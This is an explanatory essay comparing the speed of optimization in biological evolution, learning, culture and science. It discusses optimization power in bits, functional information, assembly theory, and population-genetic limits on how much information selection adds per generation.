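# Measuring the speed of optimization across biological evolution, learning, culture and science

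## Four processes and what their speed could mean

An optimization process reliably produces outcomes that rank high in some ordering, whether or not a mind directs it. Over many generations, natural selection produces eyes and wings, which randomly shuffled matter would almost never form. Animals learning from experience, communities handing down skills and scientists testing hypotheses are also optimization processes. Writers on evolution, technology and artificial intelligence often rank the four by speed, with natural selection by far the slowest, and a few give numerical estimates.

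In a June 2008 blog post, *Optimization and the Singularity*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection needs hundreds of generations for any result and millions of years for a complex new design, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. His 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives figures for natural selection. Suppose a new gene gives its bearers 3% more children than the other members of a population of 100,000. The gene has a 6% chance of spreading to every member, and if it does, that takes 768 generations on average. A complex organ needs many such genes, and a gene that helps only in combination with another is barely selected for until the other is common. The genes therefore spread one after another, which takes several million years.

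The figure of 768 generations comes from standard population genetics, but it is the delay for a single gene. Many genes can spread through a sexually reproducing population at once, so the delay does not give the rate at which selection produces improvements. The figure of millions of years is less certain. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, modelled a light-sensitive patch turning into a focused lens eye through small improvements. Using deliberately unfavourable assumptions, they estimated that this would take at most a few hundred thousand years. The process has been calculated but not observed; *The Evolution of Complex Organs* describes a theoretical model in which some length, width or protein density changes by 0.005% each generation. A later project, *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*,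 let users vary the assumptions. Its preliminary analyses supported the original figure of about 364,000 generations, with the caution that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye and leaves out the nerves that make it useful.

### What varies, what selects, what lasts

Natural selection works on populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that cause those different rates. In Darwin's example, long-legged wolves catch more prey, leave more cubs, and pass on their long legs. Mutation and gene reshuffling supply the variation, genes preserve the result, and each step takes one generation.

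The selecting is harder to define because it includes everything that affects which organisms survive and breed, such as prey, rivals, mates and weather. Yudkowsky regards natural selection as far simpler than a cat. A reader replying to the 2008 post disagreed, arguing that the whole ecosystem does the selecting and is no simpler than the creature. Anyone comparing what goes into the process with what comes out has to decide whether to count the ecosystem as an input.

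Individual learning happens within one lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, defines it as learning by observing or interacting directly with the environment. An animal tries different actions, some followed by food and others by pain, and the ones followed by food become more frequent. Each step is a trial, which may last a second. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner held that this is the same kind of causation as natural selection, and that it also governs the evolution of cultures. Skinner remarked in *Upon Further Reflection*, in a passage reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that of the three processes only individual learning is fast enough for an observer to follow from moment to moment.

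Nearly everything an animal learns is also lost when it dies, which is why Yudkowsky gives animal brains a minor place in the history of design. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich give the example of a creature that cannot imitate. It might improve its bow throughout its life, but its offspring would have to start again from whatever design their genes supplied.

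Cultural evolution is change over time in socially learned skills, beliefs and artefacts. The guiding idea in Mesoudi's *Cultural Evolution* (2024) is that cultural change is itself an evolutionary process and can be studied with evolutionary tools. Variation comes from copying errors, tinkering and mixing. Boyd and colleagues point out that an Inuit bowyer who copies the bow of the best maker in the village and the sinew plaiting of the best hunter in the next one might end up with a better bow than anyone had before, without anyone inventing anything. Selection occurs because learners tend to copy successful or prestigious people. Memory, tools and eventually writing preserve the results.

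These changes can be slow. By the same account, North American blacksmiths took at least a century to give the axe head a heavier, flattened back, and the European ship's rudder took more than five hundred years to reach its modern form.

Culture has no obvious unit step. A skill may pass from parent to child once in 25 years or from neighbour to neighbour in a day. Counting copies also doesn't capture everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a home cook who learns dozens of recipes, drops most of them and makes a few again and again. A recipe can therefore succeed through repeated use in one kitchen without spreading to any other.

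Scientists vary hypotheses, instruments and methods, select among them through experiment and colleagues' criticism, and preserve what survives in the published record. A step could be an experiment, a paper or a change of theory, and these happen at very different speeds. Yudkowsky places science at the meta level (the process that does the improving) rather than the object level (the designs being improved). On this view, science is a recent change in how people learn, and a shallow one compared with the brain that carries it out. The four processes therefore overlap. A chemist learns individually, using inherited skills, inside an institution that culture built, so treating the speeds of the four processes as separate measurements would be double counting.

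Some theorists go further and see one mechanism in all four processes. The psychologist Donald Campbell called it blind variation and selective retention, which means repeatedly trying things without foresight and keeping what works. Gary Cziko defends a version of this in the chapter *Universal Selection Theory* of *Without Miracles*. He concedes, for example, that a locksmith can make a key fit without trial and error by pressing a blank into the lock and filing it along the marks. But he argues that such cases transmit a fit that already existed, and that new knowledge still has to come from variation and selection.

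Gabora (2013) argues that human creativity does not work by variation and selection. When a painter makes a series of sketches, each one changes the standard by which the painter judges the next, so the sketches are not a generation from which the best is selected. If Gabora is right, we cannot count an artist's or designer's drafts as trials and compare the total with a number of births.

### Quantity, clock and baseline

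A speed is an amount of change divided by a time. Both are obvious for a moving car, but not for the evolution of eyes or the development of axes. To state a speed for either of these, we have to choose a quantity (what has changed), a clock (years, generations or trials) and a baseline (what the change is compared with).

In an invented example, four correct comparisons of speed give different answers about whether beetles or potters change faster. In a colony of beetles, the small ones tend to die young, and the average length rises from 4.0 to 4.4 millimetres in a year, or ten generations. In a village, the jars that potters make go from 20 to 26 centimetres tall over 25 years, or one generation. The beetles change faster in percentage per year, at 10% against roughly 1%. The potters change faster in percentage per generation, at 30% against about 1%, and in millimetres per year, at 2.4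 against 0.4. The fourth comparison is again in percentage per year, but counts only the beetles' change due to selection. Suppose that average length rose by 9.5% in a second colony, kept in the same room on the same food, although its small beetles survived as well as the large ones. Selection then accounts for only about half a percentage point of the first colony's 10% increase, which is less than the potters' 1%.

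In biology, the speed of evolution depends on whether time is counted in generations or years. The eye model's 364,000 generations come to a few hundred thousand years for a small animal that breeds yearly, and to about nine million for a species with 25-year generations. Boyd and colleagues, who hold that culture outruns genes in human beings, note that bacteria adapt genetically at great speed because their generations last minutes. The choice of unit can even determine whether any change appears. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, two variants may leave the same number of offspring per generation while one of them breeds twice as fast. The faster breeder takes over in calendar time, though a comparison by generation shows no difference between them.

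The baseline is the easiest of the three to leave unstated. Yudkowsky uses random assembly, and randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost never produce a vehicle of any kind. A working bow is extremely improbable by that standard. If the baseline is instead a decent bow with one tiny random change, the chance of an improvement is close to half.

How much of the afternoon's design is credited to the programmer, and how much to what the programmer inherited, depends heavily on this choice of baseline. The programmer starts with a language, a computer, years of schooling and a brain that, as Yudkowsky says, natural selection spent millions of years making. Without that inheritance, intelligent effort looks much slower. Boyd and colleagues cite Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of the 1840s, whose men spent two winters trapped in the ice, the second on King William Island, and all died.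 Central Inuit have lived around that island for at least 700 years. Franklin's men had the same kind of brain and two years to learn, but they could not work out how to live there.

Yudkowsky also loosely defines the quantity he compares. A hundred interdependent parts of software and a vertebrate eye are both "complex designs", but his comparison doesn't show that they are equal amounts of design.

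### Logarithms, bits and doubling times

Speeds in this subject differ by factors of thousands or billions, so people use logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you must double 1 to reach it. It is 3 for 8, 10 for 1,024, and just under 20 for a million. The natural logarithm, written ln, counts factors of e (about 2.718) instead of doublings. One factor of e equals about 1.44 doublings.

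The 768 generations come from a formula of this kind in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay:

generations to spread = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the population size and s is the gene's advantage, 0.03 for a 3% advantage. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, and twice that divided by 0.03 is about 768 generations. A population five times as large needs only 875 generations, because the logarithm grows slowly. Halving the advantage doubles the number of generations.

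A bit is one halving of a set of possibilities. A result that chance would produce once in 1,024 tries is worth 10 bits, and two independent results of that kind are worth 20, because bits add when probabilities multiply. Cziko gives the example of a thief who has a stolen bank card but not its PIN. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the right one is worth about 13.3 bits, and since a wrong guess gives no hint of the right code, the thief may need all 10,000 tries. If a faulty machine confirmed each correct digit separately, 40 tries would be enough, though the code would still be worth 13.3 bits. Bits measure how small the target is, but the time needed to hit it also depends on whether partial successes count, as they do in cumulative selection.

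Bits also measure storage, and mixing the two uses causes confusion. In a lecture, *Life in the Universe* (1996), the physicist Stephen Hawking compared genes with books. He estimated that useful information in human DNA has changed by perhaps a few million bits in the several million years since our ancestors split from the other apes, or about one bit a year. English-language publishers were bringing out some 50,000 new books a year, which hold around a hundred billion bits. Hawking granted that most of this is garbage, but still estimated that books add useful information millions, if not billions, of times faster than DNA does. His DNA figure covers only useful change, while his book figure covers everything printed, and a page of random letters takes at least as many bits to store as a page of physics. His discount for garbage is a guess, and the size of the ratio depends on it.

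Anything that grows by a steady percentage has a doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by that percentage. The invented beetles, growing 10% a year, would double in length in about seven years. They would not keep growing at that rate, and a rate measured over one year is a poor guide to the next fifty. In the eye model, growth of 0.005% per generation means a doubling about every 14,000 generations. The whole change from flat patch to lens eye is equivalent to about 26 doublings of a single length.

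Researchers have tried to compare the four processes on several scales, including optimization power (how improbable a result is, in bits), the bits that selection can store in a genome per generation, the bits a person learns in a lifetime, proportional change in traits such as beaks and arrowheads, counts of inventions and discoveries, and growth in population and economic output. The results differ widely. Boyd and colleagues report that culture changes traits about fifty times faster than genes do, measured per generation, while Hawking puts the ratio at millions or billions, measured per year. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed in 2008 over whether a trend fitted to earlier processes still holds after a new one arrives.

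## Optimization power: counting the improbability of a result in bits

A probability has no unit, so improbability might put a wing, a bow and a computer program on a single scale. Yudkowsky proposed such a scale in two blog posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. To use it, list every outcome that could have happened, and rank the outcomes from worst to best according to what the process tends towards. Then find the fraction that are at least as good as the actual outcome, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

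optimization power = −log₂(M / N)

Here N is the number of possible outcomes, and M is the number at least as good as the one achieved, including that one. If there are eight outcomes and the process reaches the second best, M/N is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

The ranking matters because improbable results also occur by chance. A shuffled pack of cards ends up in one of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so each order has an improbability of about 226 bits, although nobody aimed for it. The score is informative only when we count the orders that are at least as good for some purpose, such as winning a particular card game.

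The best of 1,024 random draws is typically in about the top thousandth of possible outcomes, which is worth about 10 bits. (The average is 10.8 because occasional lucky draws pull it up.) Each further bit requires twice as many draws, so 20 bits take about a million draws and 100 bits take about 10³⁰. Even a single random draw scores above zero, averaging 1.4 bits if there are many outcomes and no ties.

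Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprising a result would be to someone who believed that no optimization process was at work, so a high score is evidence that one was. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this depends on what the suspected optimizer would have done. If it would certainly have reached 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against it, even though chance would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

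### The same formula in biology

The population geneticist Motoo Kimura used the same logarithm decades earlier. His 1961 paper *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that it would occur by chance. Kimura estimated that the higher animals have accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago. He calculated this from a rate per generation, so he did not need a list of possible animals.

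In 2003, five years before Yudkowsky's posts, the biologist Jack Szostak defined "functional information" as minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a chosen function at least as well as a given one. This is the same as optimization power when outcomes are ranked by how well they perform that function. For example, RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, so there are about a million possible chains of ten blocks. If only one of them could speed up a certain reaction by at least a certain amount, it would have 20 bits of functional information for that reaction.

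The mineralogist Robert Hazen, Szostak and two colleagues work through three cases in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). One is a thought experiment about ten-letter messages that would bring a fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so would some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 141 trillion possible strings would work, so each of those is worth about 37 bits (they give 36).

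Another case uses Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The researchers generated ten million random programs of 300 instructions each, without any evolution, and counted how often each one carried out a particular logical operation. Programs that did so more often were rarer, but the number of bits jumped when going from 48 repetitions to 49 and again from 58 to 59. These jumps appeared every time they ran the experiment. The researchers attribute them to several unrelated families of solutions, each with a maximum number of repetitions, beyond which no program in that family qualifies. A sample of ten million cannot reveal anything rarer than one in ten million, so the method can measure at most about 23 bits.

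The third case comes from real chemistry. Szostak's group had found 11 classes of RNA that bind to GTP, a small molecule common in cells. Binding ten times as tightly took about 10 more bits, so such molecules were about a thousand times rarer. This measured relationship between improbability and performance holds only for this function. The researchers could not examine every possible sequence, because a chain of 100 building blocks has about 10⁶⁰ of them and the largest experiments of this kind start with about 10¹⁶ molecules.

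### A proposed law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues (2023) proposed a new law of nature: functional information rises whenever a system can take many configurations and something selects among them for a function. They apply the law to stars and minerals as well as organisms. For a mineral, the function can simply be to persist. They suggest that on Saturn's moon Titan, selection might favour graphene, a form of carbon, because it can hold hydrogen that would help to replenish the methane on which Titan's chemistry depends. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for graphene there.

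Part of the law is true by definition. The better the performance, the fewer configurations can match it, so within a fixed set of possibilities anything that improves performance also raises functional information. Wong and colleagues add that functional information can also rise because the set of possibilities grows, which makes speeds harder to compare. Suppose people writing to the fire brigade could now use the ten digits as well, but no message containing a digit would work. FIREONMAIN would do exactly what it did before, but its functional information would be almost 5 bits higher.

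The most common criticism is that nobody can calculate the quantity. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this for most systems of interest, since the calculation requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex*, the astrobiologist Sara Walker doubted that any experiment could show the law to be right or wrong. Hazen conceded that nobody can calculate the figure even for a single living cell, but compared the problem to the asteroid belt, whose motions are too complicated to calculate exactly but can be approximated well enough to steer spacecraft through it. The comparison seems generous, because navigators can check a predicted orbit against the asteroid's observed position, and there is no such check on an estimate for a cell.

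### Assembly theory

Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin have developed a rival scale that doesn't need a list of possibilities or a function. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, define an object's assembly index as the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. With letters as the parts, BANANA has an index of 4: join B to A, join N to A, join BA to NA, and add a second NA. For molecules, the parts are chemical bonds. Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, gives an index of 7 for the amino acid asparagine, 12 for tryptophan and 21 for ATP, which carries energy in cells.

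Sharma and colleagues combine the index with the number of copies of each object, to get a quantity they call assembly:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N_T

Here aᵢ is the index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is its number of copies, and N_T is the total number of objects. Each extra joining step multiplies an object's contribution by about 2.7. A unique object contributes nothing. The reasoning is that chance could produce one elaborate object but would almost never make many copies of it, so large numbers of copies are evidence of selection.

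Walker prefers this scale because counting possibilities is problematic. An estimated 10⁶⁰ molecules of up to 30 atoms can be made from just carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and sulphur, while a standard database lists roughly a thousand small molecules that organisms use. The listed molecules are about 10⁻⁵⁷ of the total, which corresponds to 189 bits. This figure is not functional information, because nobody knows how many of the other molecules would have served a cell equally well. Walker also objects that researchers choose which function to score after seeing what life on Earth does.

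Critics replied that assembly theory was not new. According to two papers, *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) and *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024), the assembly index is a version of LZ compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files, which save space by storing a repeated piece only once. In *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (2024), Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues tested the claim on data that the theory's proponents had published. The index had a correlation of 0.87 with a standard compression measure across 99 molecules, and 0.9 with one of the simplest coding schemes across 18 extracts. They concluded that the index separates living from non-living samples no better than older measures.

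Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, defended the theory with examples of two objects that have the same score on one scale and different scores on the other. They also proved that finding the assembly index is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every long string. ZIP-style compression is fast, so it cannot be the same calculation. However, *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) proves that a string's index equals the size of its smallest grammar, roughly the shortest set of rules that regenerates the string. The critics were therefore wrong to equate the index with ZIP, but right that it measures how far a string can be compressed. Walker's group now also uses grammar algorithms to estimate the index more efficiently (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Assembly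 Spaces*).

The other dispute is about using the index to detect life. In the proponents' experiments, only samples from living things contained molecules with an index above about 15. Hazen and colleagues calculated, in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (2024), that molecule-like units in two rare minerals reach 21, although these minerals form without life. Walker, Mathis and colleagues answered, in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* (2024), that these figures are theoretical, whereas their threshold comes from measurements of organic molecules.

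Assembly theory has a more basic limitation for comparing optimization processes. Sharma and colleagues state that they do not model differences in function, so two bows that take the same number of joining steps have the same index, even if one shoots twice as far. The index also depends on the choice of parts. For BANANA, it falls from 4 to 2 if the parts are the syllables BA and NA rather than letters. A later version of the equation, in *The Physics of Causation* (2026), includes a constant measured in energy per mole for molecules, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for bows.

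### The baseline and the ranking

Optimization power depends even more heavily on what we count as possible. Take an invented watch that weighs 50 grams and has 30 different parts, which fit together in only one order. The assembled watch scores 108 bits compared with random orders of its parts. It scores over 10²⁰ bits compared with random arrangements of its atoms, even if only one atom in a thousand had to be in the right one of two places. It scores 1 bit compared with the work of an apprentice who has fitted 28 parts correctly and tosses a coin to order the last two. The score of a Toyota Corolla, Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization*, varies in the same way. The car has roughly 10²⁹ atoms, but the parts of its air conditioner would go together in only thousands of ways, which limits the score to perhaps a dozen bits.

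Human ability can also serve as a baseline. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that a solution that seems obvious to a person feels probable and so gets little credit, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. He also discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game, so a thousand wins could count as one achievement or as a thousand.

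The ranking raises a different difficulty, because we can choose it after seeing the result. Thirty coin tosses give some random-looking string of heads and tails, and if we suppose that somebody wanted exactly that string, the result scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed goal must improve our predictions of other observations by more than enough to justify the added assumption. This works well for chess players, whose goal stays the same from game to game.

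Natural selection is harder to measure this way. Fitness ranks the variants in a population, but only in one environment and against the rivals present at the time. Gene variant A may displace B, B may displace C, and C may displace A. No consistent ranking fits such a cycle, and Yudkowsky concludes that we cannot treat selection as optimizing while it goes round one. A trait's function can also change. Wong and colleagues mention that feathers may have served for warmth and display before any animal flew with them. An early feather might score many bits as insulation and almost none as a flight surface, so the number of bits in the evolution of a wing depends on which function we score at each stage.

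### Attempts to repair the measure

Counting outcomes works only if they are finite in number and equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 blog post, replaces the count with a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the process does nothing. Optimization power is then minus the base-2 logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. This version can handle infinitely many outcomes and requires a stated default distribution, but it includes no rule for choosing one. A reader commented that finding the right default distribution is really the whole problem. It is easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, but saying how much easier already requires the measure of difficulty we are looking for.

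A lucky result also scores as highly as a skilful one. This can be fixed by scoring each action by the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose you hold one of 1,024 lottery tickets. A win scores 10 bits, but leaving the draw to chance scores only about a hundredth of a bit on average, whereas rigging it scores the full 10.

These versions still use only ranks, so the size of an improvement doesn't affect the score. If three outcomes are equally likely and worth 100, 99 and 0 points, reaching the one worth 99 scores 0.6 bits, and it would score the same if it were worth 1 point. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly scores 1 bit, the same as making a coin land on heads.

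Taking account of size requires utilities, numbers that express how much better one outcome is than another. Like Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, and a sound measure should not depend on either. One proposal in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is to measure every utility from the worst outcome, then calculate what share of the default expected gain comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This share does not depend on the choice of zero or unit, but it does depend on the worst outcome in the list, so adding a disaster that has no chance of happening can change the scores of real outcomes. The proposal also fails on the three outcomes above. The worst one contributes no gain, so the top two always supply all of it, and reaching the second best scores 0 bits whether it is worth 99 points or 1.

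The AI researcher John Wentworth turns utilities into probabilities by giving each outcome a weight of 2 raised to the power of its utility. The action with the highest expected utility is then the one whose results take the fewest bits to describe under those probabilities, and the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities. This comparison takes account of the size of a gain, and an impossible disaster does not affect it. But doubling every utility doubles this difference, and since the unit of utility is arbitrary, so is the score. Alex Altair, another writer on optimization, ran into the same problem when trying to define optimization power as the rate at which utility changes.

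All of these versions except Altair's give an amount of optimization, so calculating a speed also requires a time. Dividing the bits by the time can be misleading, because the average speed can change even when the searcher does the same thing throughout. The random searcher from the start of this section scores about 10 bits in 1,024 draws but needs about a million draws to reach 20, so its average speed is about 500 times lower over the first million draws than over the first 1,024. The total number of bits also doesn't account for wasted resources. As a reader of *Optimization* pointed out, the best method by that standard is usually to try everything, and Yudkowsky proposes dividing by the resources used.

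A process that keeps partial successes need not slow down in this way. The thief at the faulty cash machine gains 3.3 bits with each confirmed digit, and the last digit is no harder to find than the first. Natural selection also keeps partial successes, so it makes sense to ask how many bits it can add in each generation.

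## How many bits natural selection stores per generation

Natural selection changes a species only when some members leave more offspring than others, and a species that loses too many members in each generation dies out. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used this constraint to estimate how fast selection can replace one version of a gene with another. Later researchers used his reasoning to calculate limits in bits, which range from a fraction of a bit per generation to hundreds or thousands.

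### The price of replacing a gene

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 organisms with one copy of each gene, 100 carry a variant that becomes useful when the climate changes. Organisms without it are now 1% more likely to die before breeding. At first, lacking the variant kills about 1,000 organisms per generation, and the number falls as the variant spreads. By the time every organism has it, about 690,000 have died for lack of it, or 6.9 times the population. If the disadvantage were only 0.1%, a tenth as many would die per generation, but the variant would take ten times as long to spread, so the total would be the same.

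To see why the strength of selection cancels out, let p be the fraction of organisms with the variant and s the disadvantage of lacking it. In each generation, a fraction s(1 − p) of the population dies for lack of the variant, and p rises by about s × p(1 − p). Each small rise in p therefore costs that rise divided by p. Adding up these costs, from the starting fraction p₀ until everyone has the variant, gives

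total cost = −ln(p₀)

measured in multiples of the population size. For a starting fraction of 1 in 1,000, this is 6.9.

Replacing a gene variant takes more deaths in organisms with two copies of each gene, especially if a single copy of the new variant has little effect. Haldane's typical figure was 30 times the population. He supposed that such deaths could make up about 10% of each generation, so one replacement would take about 300 generations. The biologist Nunney explains that, if Haldane was right, a species is unlikely to replace genes faster than this over the long run.

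Grant and Flake (1974), in *Solutions to the Cost-of-Selection Dilemma*, argued that there are realistic ways around the limit. Some depend on how genes interact or whether offspring inherit them together, and others on the size and structure of the population. For example, if the organisms that die tend to lack several useful variants, one death helps spread all of those variants.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura converted Haldane's cost into bits. A variant that makes no difference to survival can still take over by luck, and its chance of doing so equals the fraction of the population that starts with it. In the invented population this is one in 1,000, so if selection makes the takeover practically certain, the result is worth about 10 bits. The cost was 6.9. The ratio between the two is always the same, because −log₂(p₀)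 equals −ln(p₀) divided by ln 2, which is 0.693. This gives

H = Lₑ / ln 2

Here H is the number of bits gained per generation, and Lₑ is the substitutional load, the fitness the population loses each generation in replacing genes.

Kimura put Lₑ at 0.199, which makes H about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, that adds up to about 145 million bits over 500 million years, which is the source of his Cambrian estimate of roughly 10⁸. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, calculated the 0.199 by assuming that evolution adjusts mutation rates, and how strongly a single copy of a harmful gene affects its carrier, to minimize the combined burden of harmful mutations and gene replacement. His other inputs were Haldane's estimate of one replacement per 300 generations and an estimate of the damage that inbreeding does. The same calculation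 predicted a mutation rate that agreed fairly well with observations of fruit flies, which supports the assumption but does not test the number of bits.

Another reason to treat 0.29 bits per generation as a ceiling is that it adds up to 86 bits over the 300 generations it takes to replace one gene. But a variant that starts as one copy in 100,000 has a one in 100,000 chance of taking over by luck, so its takeover amounts to only 17 bits. Kimura's formula counts every selective death in full, even if the death did little to spread the gene.

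In 1968 Kimura compared mammals' proteins and estimated that a mammalian species replaces one pair of DNA letters about every two years. Selection could not replace letters that fast under Haldane's limit, so Kimura concluded that most of the replacements happened by chance. Such replacements change the DNA without adding any bits in his sense, so the number of changed letters is a poor measure of how much selection has done.

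### Sex and the speed limit

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit that he first published in 1995. If couples have n offspring on average, selection can add at most about

log₂(n / 2)

bits per generation in the long run. In a stable population, only two of each couple's offspring survive to breed. If there are 16, the survivors are one in eight, which is three halvings, or 3 bits. If there are four, the limit is 1 bit. The limit applies to the species as a whole, so improvements to its eyes, immune system and brain have to share it.

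Worden counts bits by how far a species has narrowed the range of its observable traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than a species that is half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed. Halving the spread of body weights, from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5, also adds one bit. A species whose average weight rose from 50 to 60 kilograms, with the same spread, would gain no bits. Worden allows that a species can briefly break the limit by recovering a trait it had lost. If moles had lost their eyes but kept the genes for building them, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

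In Worden's main example, a fish evolves an organ that detects electric fields. The organ takes 40 bits of design and gives the fish 20% more offspring. A fish would almost never get all 40 bits right at once by chance, so Worden divides the work into ten stages, each adding 4 bits and a 2% advantage. One fish in 16 has the right 4 bits by luck, and with a 2% advantage these fish need about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which is about 0.03 bits per generation.

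Worden also applies the limit to the human brain. If animals' nervous systems gained a tenth of a bit per generation for 100 million generations, they would have gained 10 million bits in total. The human brain has expanded rapidly for only about 2 million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years. At the same rate, that adds 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. He concludes that the human brain is mostly a larger version of other primates' brains, and that language must have reused abilities that were already there.

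The physicist David MacKay had reached a very different answer in a 1999 paper and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model, which Worden describes, a genome is a row of G positions, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. If offspring inherit all their genes from one parent, apart from mutations, the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation. If offspring mix the genes of two parents, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation, or about 10,000 for a genome of 10⁸ positions.

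Mixing matters because selection needs differences between organisms. Suppose G is 10,000 and the genomes start out random. They have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of about 50, and the fitter half averages about 5,040. Without mixing, the descendants of the best few organisms soon take over, and then only new mutations create differences. With thorough mixing, the offspring average 5,040 but the standard deviation is again about 50, so selection can add another 40.

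MacKay counted good positions, which are not the same as bits of improbability. A random genome has 5,040 or more good positions about one time in five, so the first generation gains only about 2 bits of improbability. After ten generations of thorough mixing, the average is about 5,400 good positions. A random genome would have that many about once in 10¹⁵ times, so the total gain is 50 bits, while Worden's limit allows 10. In this model, then, the limit fails even when the gain is measured in bits of improbability.

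Worden replies that the model is too unrealistic to matter. A protein's shape does not depend on the number of good letters in its gene, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails. He argues that fitness is at least a product of many factors rather than a sum. But a product alone doesn't support his limit. If each good position multiplies fitness by 1.01, the organisms with the most good positions are still the fittest, and the same half survives. MacKay's result fails only when parts are useless without each other, as in Worden's reaction chain.

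Worden's figure of 1,300 generations for the electric fish assumes that the ten stages happen one after another. He could think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of an existing improvement. But many genes can spread through a sexual population at once, so ten independently useful stages could all spread in about 130 generations. Sex would save little time only if each stage depended on the one before.

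Both kinds of improvement exist. Many genes have small effects on traits such as height, and these effects roughly add up. The parts of a new organ are more likely to depend on each other.

### How much a genome can keep

Selection also has to remove the errors organisms make when copying their DNA, which might limit how much information a genome can hold. Yudkowsky (2007) tried to calculate that limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He assumed about 1 bit of selection per generation, as typical for mammals, and one copying error per 100 million DNA letters.

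Yudkowsky's argument relied on the rule "one mutation, one death". A very harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. Removing either mutation takes one death, so preserving any meaningful DNA letter takes about the same amount of selection. Yudkowsky concluded that selection in mammals could maintain at most about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes, out of the 3 billion in the human genome.

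Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check this, and it did not give the expected result. In an addendum he withdrew the calculation, though he still believed that evolution has some limits of this kind. In a second version of the program, by Wei Dai, the amount of information that selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the amount. Yudkowsky's argument had predicted that it would only double.

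Yudkowsky later explained the mistake in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Even if removing each mutation takes a death, one death can remove many mutations. Suppose that all 3 billion letters of the genome matter, so that each copy picks up about 30 new errors. If the average organism carries 1,400 errors, the standard deviation is about 37, the square root of 1,400. When the worse half of the population dies without breeding, the average falls by about 30, which cancels the new errors. A genome of 3 billion meaningful letters could therefore survive with only 1,400 errors. The calculation refutes Yudkowsky's limit, but it doesn't show that the whole human genome is meaningful, because it assumes random mating and selection that always removes the worse half, which no real population achieves.

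Readers of the 2007 post also objected that selection can preserve more meaningful DNA than it chose letter by letter. If a copying accident duplicates a gene and the duplicate takes on a new function, the organism gains thousands of useful letters, although selection only had to keep or discard the change. Yudkowsky agreed that the limit of 1 bit per generation does not restrict the number of altered letters.

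Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, uses a thought experiment to define the information that selection puts into a genome. Alice is in prison and can send Bob a message only by selectively breeding fruit flies in her cell. She eventually releases them, and Bob catches one and reads its DNA. The most information she can reliably send this way is the most that selection can write into a single fly. Bob may catch only one because every fly must carry the instructions for building a fly.

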